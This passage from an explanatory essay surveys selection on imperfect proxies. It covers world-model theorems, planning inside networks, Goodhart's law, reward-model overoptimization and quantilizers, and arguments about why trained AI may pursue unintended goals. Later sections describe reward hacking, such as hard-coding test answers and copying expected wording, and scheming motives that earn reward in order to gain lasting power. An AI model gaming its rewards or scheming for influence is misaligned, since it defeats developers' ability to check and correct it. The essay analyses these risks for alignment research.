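| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most k |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most k |

A perfect agent switches buttons between k = 6 and k = 7. From this switch, an observer who knows nothing about the door and never sees the robot push it can infer that it opens with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 pushes, the range narrows to between 0.694 and 0.704. Similar bets reveal the probability P that any given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

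An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong k, but only where the two bets are close enough for its regret to allow a mistake. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For the door, an agent with a regret of 0.1 determines the probability to within 0.07 if n is 101, and to within 0.007 if n is 10,001. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate determines it to within about 0.02 when n is 10,001. The relative error can still be large for rare transitions, so an agent may ignore some of them.

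Richens and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on different amounts of random experience. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But the average error of the extracted model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the longest goal length at which an agent's average regret stayed within 0.04.

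The theorem fails for goals the agent must reach in a single step. To open a door on the next step, a robot needs to know only which action is most likely to open it, and the same choice is right whether that action works nine times in ten or one time in ten. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for such goals does not let us bound the transition probabilities.

For longer goals, "contains a world model" means that an observer can calculate the model from the agent's choices. A huge table listing the right choice for every goal would also contain a world model in this sense, even though no part of it would look like a map of the environment. The theorem is therefore strong evidence about what a capable agent must have learned in training, but much weaker evidence about how the agent is organized.

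### Average competence and hidden states

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only low average regret over the bets, and allows the agent to choose at random. If one bet succeeds with probability ½ + m and the other with probability ½ − m, an agent that picks the worse one with probability w has a regret of

δ = w × 4m/(1 + 2m)

At k = 6 in the door example, m is 0.15, so always choosing the worse bet gives a regret of 0.46. An agent whose regret on this bet is 0.05 therefore chooses wrongly at most 11% of the time. The estimate of the door's probability is the sum of the agent's probabilities of betting on "more than k" for k from 0 to n, minus one half, all divided by n.

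With an average regret of 1% and 10,000 trials per bet, Nayebi's bound limits the average error to about 0.03. More trials can't reduce the bound to zero if the average regret stays at 1%, because an agent with low average regret may still be badly wrong about a few transitions.

Nayebi also covers environments that the agent can only partly observe, which Richens and colleagues had left open. The agent now bets on what it will observe after a given sequence of actions. To keep its average regret low, it must bet correctly whenever the odds are clearly uneven, but this reveals little about its probabilities, since it would make the same bet at 60% as at 90%. Varying the stakes solves this, as it did with the rain forecasts. The agent chooses between betting on the observation and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and the chance at which it switches reveals its estimate. With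 ten lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05.

These bets can also show that an agent needs memory. Suppose a light at the start of a corridor is either red or green. After red, the left door at the far end opens nine times in ten, and the right door opens otherwise. The odds are reversed after green. The far end looks the same in both cases, so an agent whose memory doesn't distinguish them has to bet the same way in both. Its average regret is 0.44 however it bets, so any agent with lower average regret must remember the colour.

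But if nobody asks the agent about the doors, it can forget the light without penalty. Nayebi accepts that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must represent distinctions its tasks never test. The bets also don't test some facts about cause and effect. For example, two treatments that each cure half of all patients might cure the same half or opposite halves, and bets on one treatment at a time can't distinguish these cases.

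Nayebi also derives results about modularity and about internal variables that resemble emotions, but the proofs establish less than these terms suggest. The modularity result shows that the agent's memory keeps the distinctions needed for each group of tests, which it can do without having separate parts for separate groups. The variables compared to emotions need only record which of several situations the agent is in.

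### Extracting a model from values

Many trained agents store more than a choice of action. For each state, action and goal, they estimate a Q-value, the total reward they can expect, with later rewards usually counting for less. The Bellman equation ties these values to the environment:

Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′|s, a) M(s′, g)

Here M(s′, g) is the reward for reaching state s′ under goal g, plus the discounted value of continuing from there. Reinforcement learning normally uses experience of the environment to find Q. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an agent's Q-values and rewards to solve for P, which it calls P-learning.

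Suppose an action can lead to three states, which are worth 0, 5 and 10 under one goal, and its Q-value is 5. The action might always lead to the middle state, or it might lead to each of the other two half the time. If only the middle state is worth anything under a second goal, the action's Q-value for that goal distinguishes the two cases. Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite deterministic environment, Q-values for one goal are almost always enough to determine where each action leads. If any action can lead to any state at random, it generally takes as many goals as there are states.

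Letcher and colleagues trained agents on a simulated two-jointed arm, using only four target positions for its fingertip. The agents' Q-values were poor, with a normalized squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. The researchers then trained new policies entirely inside this model. In the original simulation, these policies performed almost optimally on goals the original agent had never practised, including reaching a particular speed of rotation. Across networks of different sizes, the rank correlation between an agent's performance and its model's error was −0.98.

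Some of this accuracy may come from the extraction method, which fits a new model and assumes that the arm moves deterministically. Richens and colleagues raise a similar doubt about decoding a network's internal activity, since the information may lie in the decoder rather than the network. Still, the strong correlation with performance suggests that much of the information comes from the agent. Letcher and colleagues have not tested the method on very large finite environments, and it doesn't cover hidden states or agents without Q-values.

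A second experiment shows how little a world model reveals about an agent's goals. Letcher and colleagues trained one agent to drive a simulated car to various positions and another to reach various speeds. The world models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics, so an observer who had only these models could hardly tell which agent had which goals. Richens and Nayebi's theorems don't reveal an agent's goals either, because the experimenter supplies the goals in both.

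### Search inside trained networks

None of these theorems implies that an agent must search its model for the best plan, which Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer requires. Evidence of search therefore has to come from examining the internals of trained networks.

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from the chess program Leela, whose neural network can pick a strong move without an outside search program. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that the network solves and that are hard to judge without considering future moves. They replaced parts of the network's internal activity with activity from a different position. Replacing the activity at squares where later moves in the solution would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of move. A simple decoder could also predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's activity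 with 92% accuracy. The replacement test is stronger evidence because a decoder may do some of the computing itself, a problem that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns about in a similar experiment with Othello.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats these tests on "forgotten" puzzles, where the network reaches the right move partway through its computation but then discards it. The paper concludes that learned priors override the look-ahead. Someone who found the look-ahead mechanism and assumed it decides the move would predict the wrong move in these positions.

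*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) examines how far ahead a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, could look in this way. It describes a transformer that searches a graph by following one branch to its end before backing up to try another. With k layers, the network can look 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps ahead, which is 5 steps for five layers and 33 for eight. Gradient-based training can find this solution from suitable examples of written-out searches, but ordinary training text may not contain such examples.

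Language models plan ahead in some simple cases. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, now an old model, writes rhyming couplets. At the end of the first line, the model already represents candidate rhymes for the end of the second, and these influence how it writes that line. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reproduces the finding in openly available models. The simpler methods it tried located stored facts but not plans, so researchers who find no planning may only have used an unsuitable method.

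A model that plans a rhyme is doing much less than searching through many plans and ranking them by a stored objective. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) finds that larger models in one family plan more, but that they learn to plan piecemeal, starting with common tasks, and do not use a single circuit for all tasks. Finding a planning circuit for rhymes is therefore weak evidence that the same model plans in other tasks.

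## Selecting on an imperfect measure

People who train networks, breed hens or hire staff can rarely select on exactly what they want, so they select on a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for it. The best-known wording of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". According to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), the social scientist Donald Campbell seems to have noticed the problem first, and the economist Charles Goodhart found it independently.

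The law gives no reason for the failure and no estimate of its size. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together:

- regressional: selecting for a high proxy also selects for error in the proxy;
- extremal: selection reaches unusual options, for which the proxy and the goal are related differently;
- causal: someone acts to raise the proxy, and the action breaks its link with the goal;
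- adversarial: other people with goals of their own exploit the choice of proxy.

### Selecting for luck

Suppose a company tests 100 job applicants, and each score is the applicant's true value plus an error. Value and error are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 100 normal draws lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top applicant scores about 3.5 on average. Value and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average each makes up half of the top score, and the top applicant's true value is only about 1.8.

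In general, to estimate how far an applicant's value is from the mean, one multiplies the score's distance from the mean by Var(value)/[Var(value) + Var(error)], which corresponds to heritability in the breeder's equation. The test is still useful, since a random applicant is worth 0 on average, though with a perfect test the chosen applicant would have been worth 2.5.

A company that took the top score at face value would usually be disappointed, even though the test is unbiased for every applicant. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions. In its simplest case (quoted in the wiki entry *Optimizer's curse*), three projects are all worth 0 and each estimate has a standard error of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is also 0.85. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of the paper's figures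 and confirmed that the disappointment shrinks as the projects' true values move further apart.

Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates by Bayesian methods, which shrink each one toward what was expected beforehand. If all the estimates are equally reliable, this corrects the forecast but doesn't change the ranking. If some are more reliable than others, it can also change which option is chosen. For example, a score of 3 on the company's test gives an adjusted estimate of 1.5, while a score of 2 on a test with a quarter of the error variance gives 1.6.

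### Rare but enormous errors

Normally distributed errors reduce the gain from 2.5 to 1.8 in this example, but more selection always helps. Other kinds of error can make more selection useless. Suppose each score equals the true value, except that a fault inflates one score in 1,000. The table gives the expected true value of the option with the highest score. In the last column, every fault adds at least 10 points, and faults twice as large are a quarter as common.

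| Options compared | No faults | Every fault adds 10 | Faults of 10 or more, without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 0.0 |

With 1,000 options, there is a 63% chance that at least one score is faulty, in which case an option with a faulty score wins. With a million options, about 1,000 scores are faulty. If all faults are the same size, the best of the options with faulty scores wins, so the winner's value is high again. If the size of the faults has no limit, the option with the largest fault wins, and its value is no better than average.

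Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of the last column. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of values above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Let V be the true value and X an independent error, and keep only options whose proxy V + X is at least t. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense) and the tail of the value is sufficiently lighter, then

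E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

so extreme selection gains nothing. If the error's tail instead falls off faster than every exponential, and the value has no upper limit, the expected value grows without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds the same dependence on tails. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, proxy and goal are even negatively correlated among the top scores.

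A score can have this problem even if it correlates highly with true value over all options. The score whose faults always add 10 has a correlation of 0.95 with true value, compared with 0.71 for the company's noisy test. But picking the top-scoring option out of 1,000 gives a true value of 1.4 with the first score and 2.3 with the second.

Whether the error is independent of the value matters as much as how heavy its tails are. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when the value lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every value. But a very high score is far more likely to come from a large error than from a large value, so under extreme selection nearly everything selected has a value below 1. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's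 law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives a second example, in which large errors tend to accompany low values and selection drives the goal toward its minimum. The goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, the reverse of what one might expect from the independent case.

### When the relationship changes

Extremal failure can occur without noise. Suppose the quality of an answer x hundred words long is 10x − x², and a developer has only seen answers of up to 200 words. Over that range quality rises from 0 to 16, so a straight line with a slope of 8 fits well. But quality peaks at 500 words and falls back to 0 at 1,000, where the line predicts 80. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency. They distinguish it from a change of regime, in which the fitted relationship is correct for the observed range but a different one holds beyond it. For example, wind speed depends on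 height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer.

In the regressional and extremal cases, someone chooses among existing options, whereas causal failure requires an intervention. If students who ask questions learn more, a teacher might award marks for the number of questions asked. But interest in the subject presumably caused both the questions and the learning. As Manheim points out, the new questions may add nothing to learning and may even hinder it. An intervention can also disturb a relationship that people understand perfectly. For example, engineers who build many windmills where the wind is strong will slow the wind.

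In the adversarial case, other people adapt to the proxy. The standard story is about colonial India, where the authorities supposedly paid for dead cobras and some people began to breed them. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a subtler version that needs no incentive. Suppose a buyer will choose the shiniest fruit, as a sign of quality, while the seller wants profit. The seller puts out only fruit for which shine and profit are both above average or both below it. This fruit is no more profitable on average than the rest, but its shiniest pieces are more profitable than average, so the buyer's selection serves the seller.

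### Muir's hens

Animal breeders have long had to deal with proxies, because selecting for one trait also changes others that share genes with it, an effect they call a correlated response. A breeder who selects hens on how many eggs they lay in single cages can increase that number, but most of the benefit may disappear if farmers keep hens in groups. *Efficiency of genomic selection in an established commercial layer breeding program* reports genetic gains of 0.39 and 0.50 for the second and third measures of laying in single cages, compared with 0.22 and 0.20 in group cages.

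Recording each hen's eggs separately within a group cage has a different flaw. The farmer wants to increase the output of the whole cage, but a hen might raise her own record and lower the cage's output by pecking her rivals and taking their food. Similarly, defectors spread in the prisoner's dilemma while average fitness falls.

*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes an experiment that selected whole cages of hens instead of individual birds. Starting in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns, Muir housed the offspring of each sire together in a multiple-bird cage and kept or rejected each family as a whole. An unselected control line, with about as many breeders as the selected line, lived in single-bird cages.

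| Selected line, per year | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 68% | 8.8% |
| Days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 52% | 68% |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |
| Egg mass per hen | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

The mortality figures are for the second and sixth generations. By the sixth, the selected hens died no more often in groups than control hens kept alone (9.1%), which led Muir to suggest that farmers might no longer need to trim hens' beaks. Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer, since days survived doubled while the daily laying rate rose by less than a third. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation.

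The result is strong evidence that choosing a better unit of selection can bring fast gains. But the experiment had no line selected on individual records, so it doesn't show how badly that method would have done. In addition, the control hens lived alone, so the comparison can't fully separate genetic improvement from the effects of any changes in how the group cages were run.

### Best of n

Developers of language models use a proxy called a reward model. They ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train a network to predict which answer people prefer. Reinforcement learning can then adjust the language model to produce answers with higher rewards. A simpler method, best-of-n selection, leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes n answers, and the developer uses the one with the highest reward.

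Researchers usually measure the strength of either method by the KL divergence of the new distribution of answers from the original one. For best-of-n, the standard formula in nats is

D = ln n − (n − 1)/n

To derive it, let u be the share of the original model's answers that score below a given answer. Best-of-n makes that answer nuⁿ⁻¹ times as probable. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of this factor, ln n + (n − 1) ln u, over the answers that best-of-n selects. Since ln u averages −1/n over those answers, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 nats, or 5.2 bits, for the best of 100.

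This derivation treats u as continuous. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that in general the formula is an upper bound. It is accurate when each possible answer is so improbable that n samples are unlikely to include the same one twice. If a model can give only two answers, each half the time, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. For the divergence in the reverse direction, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of n − 1 − ln n, which is 94 nats for the best of 100.

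### How reward models hold up

The classic measurements are by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human raters. It labelled the comparisons from which smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned. As selection on a proxy got stronger, the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n it followed

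R = d(α − βd), where d = √D

which peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues fitted this curve to data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could withstand more selection. Reinforcement learning used up far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods.

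Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between the early gains in proxy and gold scores to regressional error. They attribute the gold score's decline mainly to extremal failure, because independent normal errors can't make that score fall. They warn that their curves may not hold for models capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, which the models they tested were not.

Later work finds the same pattern in other settings. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the proxy is a rubric, a list of criteria for grading answers. On medical questions of a different kind, the trained model's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240. By step 600 it had fallen, while the proxy score had climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines under direct preference optimization, which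 trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

A more accurate proxy can be a worse target for optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge short stories. Some judges reasoned in writing before each verdict, and others answered at once. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold judge on a fixed set of stories. But when the judges were used to train story-writing models, the writers trained with quick judges reached the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. With judges and writers of 4 billion parameters, the quick judge's writer reached a gold rating of 961. The reasoning judge's writer peaked at 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 that a writer reached with an untrained reasoning judge.

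The two kinds of judge also had different training methods, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. The gold judge matched readers' votes on only 79% of human-written story pairs, and a follow-up with another judge was inconclusive. Still, accuracy on a fixed set of stories isn't enough to predict how a judge will perform on new stories that a model writes to score well with it.

### Limiting how hard one selects

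If the goal first rises and then falls, an obvious remedy is to stop early. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a given amount of data allows one to go. In their model, the true rewards of different answers are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K nats, the gain is at most

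σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further selection can't help without more data. Data also helps slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192. The peak gain grew roughly with the square root of ln M. For the smallest proxy, ln M fit the data almost as well, so the experiments support slow growth more firmly than they support the exact formula.

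Developers can also try to predict the gain before they optimize. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) approximates the gain as A√D + BD, where D is the divergence. A reflects how closely proxy and human ratings vary together, and B shows whether the gain is starting to level off. Choi and colleagues estimate both from items that several people have rated. For the company's hiring test, A is 1 and B is 0, so the predicted gain at a divergence of 0.1 nats is about 0.32. The predictions were more accurate than simpler ones on new items, but Choi and colleagues checked them only up to 0.1 nats, and even picking the better of two answers produces a divergence of 0.19 nats.

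In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the new model and the original. Kwa and colleagues prove that this doesn't guarantee better answers if rewards are heavy-tailed. Suppose the share of the original model's answers with a reward above s is 1/s³. A new model could behave exactly as before, except that once in 100,000 answers it writes one that scores over a million. This adds at least 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats, but hardly changes the true value of the model's answers. If rewards were normally distributed, raising the average by 10 standard deviations would require a divergence of 50 nats.

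The proof shows that such models exist, but not that training would find them. When Kwa and colleagues sampled rewards from two open reward models, most of the distributions looked light-tailed. A search for extreme rewards found an answer only 1.9 points above average, and it was so improbable that giving it once in 100 answers would require a KL divergence of 13 nats. So heavy tails probably don't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suspect instead that errors and true value depend on each other. In Gao and colleagues' own experiments, a KL penalty didn't improve the gold score available at a given divergence, and had much the same effect as stopping training early.

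In 2016, the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a different limit, the quantilizer. It picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of a trusted baseline distribution instead of taking the best option. No option is then more than 1/q times as probable as under the baseline, so the expected harm from any kind of bad option is at most 1/q times what it is under the baseline, whatever caused the proxy's error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) similarly argues that typical options avoid extremal failure and that optimizing too hard leaves the typical range.

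In the example with faults of unlimited size, a quantilizer with q = 1% picks an option with a faulty score one time in ten, and its choice is worth about 2.4 on average. The best-scoring of a million options is worth 0. Best-of-n has the same guarantee with 1/q replaced by n, which is why comparing only 100 options was safe in that example. The guarantee is weak if the baseline carries a serious risk, and an agent that quantilizes each of many successive steps separately can multiply that risk many times.

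### Better measures, and when hard selection is safe

A better proxy allows harder selection. If the company averaged four tests with independent errors, the top scorer among 100 applicants would be worth 2.2 instead of 1.8. But averaging doesn't remove an error that all four tests share. WATTAgNet's *Genomic selection programs prepare today's layers for varied environments* explains that poultry breeders measure many traits and also vary the conditions, placing families in several types of housing because some do well in one type and badly in another.

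Manheim also suggests imagining beforehand how people might game a measure, keeping the measure secret, or choosing among several measures at random. Secrecy makes gaming harder, but the people being measured may lose trust. For reward models, developers can collect new comparisons as the language model changes. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, improves the result by an amount proportional to ln k. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from eight to sixteen. Adding rounds would not reduce regressional error.

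Some proxies don't need this protection. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that is always wrong by the same amount ranks options as the goal does, so selecting on it can't do harm. The same holds for any proxy that preserves the ranking. Selection can also work with an imperfect ranking. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that if the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the goal rises without limit as selection gets stronger, even though its correlation with the proxy among the selected options falls to zero. They call this the benign form of Goodhart's law.

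The reply is correct, and it means that Goodhart's law isn't a law in the strict sense. But whether a proxy is safe depends on its errors among the options that strong selection will reach, and people usually haven't seen those options yet. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes an automated search for better prompts. One change raised the model's score for matching the expected explanations from 23% to 80%, but the model had copied the expected wording and was no more precise at finding defects.

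## Arguments that carry selection over to trained AI systems

Alignment researchers worry less about copied wording, which is easy to notice when someone reads the answers, than about a system that scores well throughout training and later turns out to pursue something its developers never wanted. Several arguments for this worry borrow from the theory of selection. Depending on the argument, selection acts on a mind's goals, the computations inside one network, or whole AI systems that compete for users.

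### The argument from human evolution

Yudkowsky has long argued from human evolution, and Hubinger and colleagues used the same comparison to illustrate how a mesa-optimizer could arise. The argument runs:

1. Natural selection favoured the human ancestors whose genes spread most, including through relatives.
2. The resulting minds pursue other things, such as sweet food, sex and friendship, even when these don't spread anyone's genes.
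3. Training a neural network resembles natural selection in the relevant ways.
4. A trained network may therefore pursue something other than its training objective.

The human case refutes the rule that selecting for a quantity always produces a mind that pursues it. In their book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw the much stronger conclusion that people will by default lose control of superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). One example can't show how often selection misses its target, so this conclusion depends on the third premise holding in some detail.

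*The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, also questions the first premise. The optimist argues that when a farmer breeds cows for milk, the cows he favours leave more calves, but nobody calls this breeding for fitness. Natural selection likewise favoured hunting, mating, making allies and avoiding disease, and people do care about these things. The optimist adds that aliens watching early humans could have predicted that their descendants would care about sex and sugar rather than gene frequencies. The pessimist answers that the link between what people care about and fitness has weakened as environments changed. Parental love, for example, tracks the spread of genes less closely in industrial societies. The optimist's description of selection is fair, but the prediction is much easier to make in hindsight, and a developer has to make it before training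 a network.

Pope (2023) disputes the third premise in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Genes don't record what a brain learns, and a brain that updates twice per second makes about 1.2 billion updates in the 20 years that evolution takes to make one. Developers, by contrast, adjust a network's parameters directly.

This difference affects what the second premise can prove. The worry about AI is that a network trained in one setting will misbehave in another. People acquire their values during their own lives, so Pope treats ancestral and modern humans as two training runs of the same learning system on different data, rather than as one trained system moved to a new setting. On this view, the mismatch between human values and fitness is no evidence about how a network will behave after training, and learning within a lifetime is a better comparison.

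Pope uses the same facts against the "sharp left turn", the idea that AI capabilities will suddenly outrun their developers' control, as human capabilities outran evolution. Human capabilities jumped because culture let each generation keep part of what the last had learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 was passed on, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes. AI training doesn't discard a comparable amount of learning that some new mechanism could start to preserve. Pope still thinks AI progress could accelerate quickly in other ways, such as AI systems doing AI research.

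Critics reply that "no evidence" is too strong. If people had turned out to deliberately maximize their number of descendants, that would have been encouraging about selection, so finding that they don't must be at least slightly discouraging. This is correct, but it doesn't settle how much weight the finding deserves. They also point out that if people's values depend so heavily on the conditions in which they learn, a network's goals may depend just as heavily on training details that developers change with every new model.

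Yudkowsky and Soares grant that natural selection and gradient descent differ, and argue that the differences make human-like values less likely. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book, argues that natural selection could pass on only what fit in a small genome. Looking like a good friend helped people's ancestors survive. A genome has no room for a complete guide to when lying is useful, so genes that made people genuine friends were a compact solution. Gradient descent can store enormous numbers of conversational patterns, so it can produce an AI that talks in a friendly way without feeling any friendship.

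The supplement exaggerates one part of this contrast by limiting natural selection to a handful of bits per generation. Hledík and colleagues' bound allows hundreds in a population of 10,000, though gradient descent probably still learns far more per step. This greater capacity also helps developers, because they can train a network on detailed examples of honest behaviour that no breeder could write into a genome. As the optimist in *The Standard Analogy* argues, evolution's only feedback was who reproduced, while developers can supply as much supervision as they like. However, a genuinely friendly system and a good imitation of one would both fit that supervision, and they might behave differently in situations it didn't cover.

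Because developers choose both the data and the rewards, some critics compare training to selective breeding instead. Breeders have produced loyal dogs, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training on human feedback, has suggested that careful breeding for friendliness could plausibly keep working far beyond human levels of ability. The pessimist in the dialogue replies that breeding has sometimes backfired. When experimenters selected insects for small subpopulations, the insects ate one another's larvae instead of laying fewer eggs, and breeding has also produced hens that bully other hens. These failures show that breeders must check how an animal achieves its score, which is hard if the animal is smarter than they are.

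### Whether reward becomes the goal

The fourth step assumes that a network could take its training objective as a goal. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that this assumption rests on a misunderstanding of what reward does. In reinforcement learning, a network acts and receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm then makes rewarded actions more likely in similar situations.

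Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the computations that led to the reward, such as recognizing rubbish and reaching for it. The robot has never pressed the button itself, so training has not strengthened any plan to press it. A robot that understood what the button does might avoid pressing it, because doing so would train it to care about the button and leave rubbish on the floor.

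Turner calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward over finishing the task when it can't have both. Selection for high reward favours such systems no more than systems that pursue something else that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for seeking reward.

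Turner cites human evolution as a case where selection for a quantity didn't produce minds that pursue it, and so accepts that a system may not pursue its training objective. This needn't be a failure, because the robot's owner wants clean floors and so hopes for a robot that cares about them rather than about reward. One of Hubinger's co-authors commented that their 2019 paper already contained the basic point of Turner's essay, but the essay goes further in denying that a reward function should be treated as stating a goal at all.

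In another comment, Christiano replied that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to get more reward by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour the first approach over time. Lukas Finnveden argued that the first approach should bring more reward because a model trained on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer will please the rater. Steven Byrnes countered that a slight advantage may not determine which approach the system learns, because training has other biases. A system that already cares about the task may also avoid the experiences that would change what it cares about.

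In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay's scope to reinforcement learning methods that adjust behaviour without using a model of the environment to plan. Turner later conceded that language models learn about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward that the rubbish robot never had. Since 2022, Turner has come to consider reward optimizers more likely, but still doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce one spontaneously.

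The shortcuts that language models take don't settle the dispute. A model that hard-codes the answers a software test expects, instead of solving the problem, has earned reward in an unintended way. It may have reward as its goal, or it may have learned only to make code pass tests. To distinguish these explanations, an experiment would have to make the model choose between reward and completing the task, as in Turner's definition.

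### The behavioral selection model

An alignment researcher proposed the behavioral selection model in December 2025 to bring such hypotheses into one framework. It assumes that training strengthens or weakens computations inside a network according to the behaviour they cause, so one should expect trained networks to contain "cognitive patterns" whose effects on behaviour get them selected. A cognitive pattern is any computation that influences the network's actions, perhaps only in certain situations. Its influence is roughly how much removing it would change the probabilities of those actions.

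A motive, in this model, is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to some result X. It needn't be part of an internal search, so the model doesn't depend on Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer. For a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score, the causal diagram is roughly:

actions → tests passed and reward model's score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term consequences

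Each arrow means "causes". To judge how strongly training favours a motive, one finds X on the diagram and asks whether an agent that pursued X would also increase its own influence in deployment. Three kinds of motive do this equally well:

| Kind of motive | What it pursues | How this earns influence | Likely behaviour in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | Reward, or influence itself | Directly | Keeps following whatever gets it selected |
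| Scheming | A result of having influence, such as many paperclips in the distant future | It needs influence to reach its goal, so it earns reward as a means | Tries to gain lasting power |
| Patchwork | Many separate causes of reward, such as passing tests or pleasing the reward model | The motives add up to the same high-reward behaviour | Depends on the mix, and may resemble behaviour in training |

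Selection favours some motives only while the agent's options are limited. An agent that wants a high number in the training log will pass tests as long as this is the only way to raise the number. If it learns to edit the log without affecting the reward used in training, the edit gains it no influence.

The motive that developers intend, such as following instructions, usually does slightly worse than the three in the table. For example, if a faulty test passes only incorrect code, an agent that does what the developers want loses the reward for passing that test. Developers can repair the test. They can also change the instructions so that exploiting the test no longer counts as disobedience, which removes the conflict between obedience and reward.

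Fitness-seeking, scheming and an ideal patchwork produce the same behaviour in training, so reward doesn't favour any of them over the others. Which one emerges depends on other considerations, and these favour different motives. Simplicity may favour a single general motive over a patchwork of special ones. Counting favours scheming, because a vast number of long-term goals give an agent a reason to earn reward. Speed favours the patchwork and, to a lesser degree, reward-seeking, since a schemer has to work out each time that reward will serve its distant goal. Earlier training on human text may favour the intended motive, if that text and the developers' documents make it familiar. The model doesn't assign weights to these considerations, so it can't be used to predict which kind of motive will emerge.

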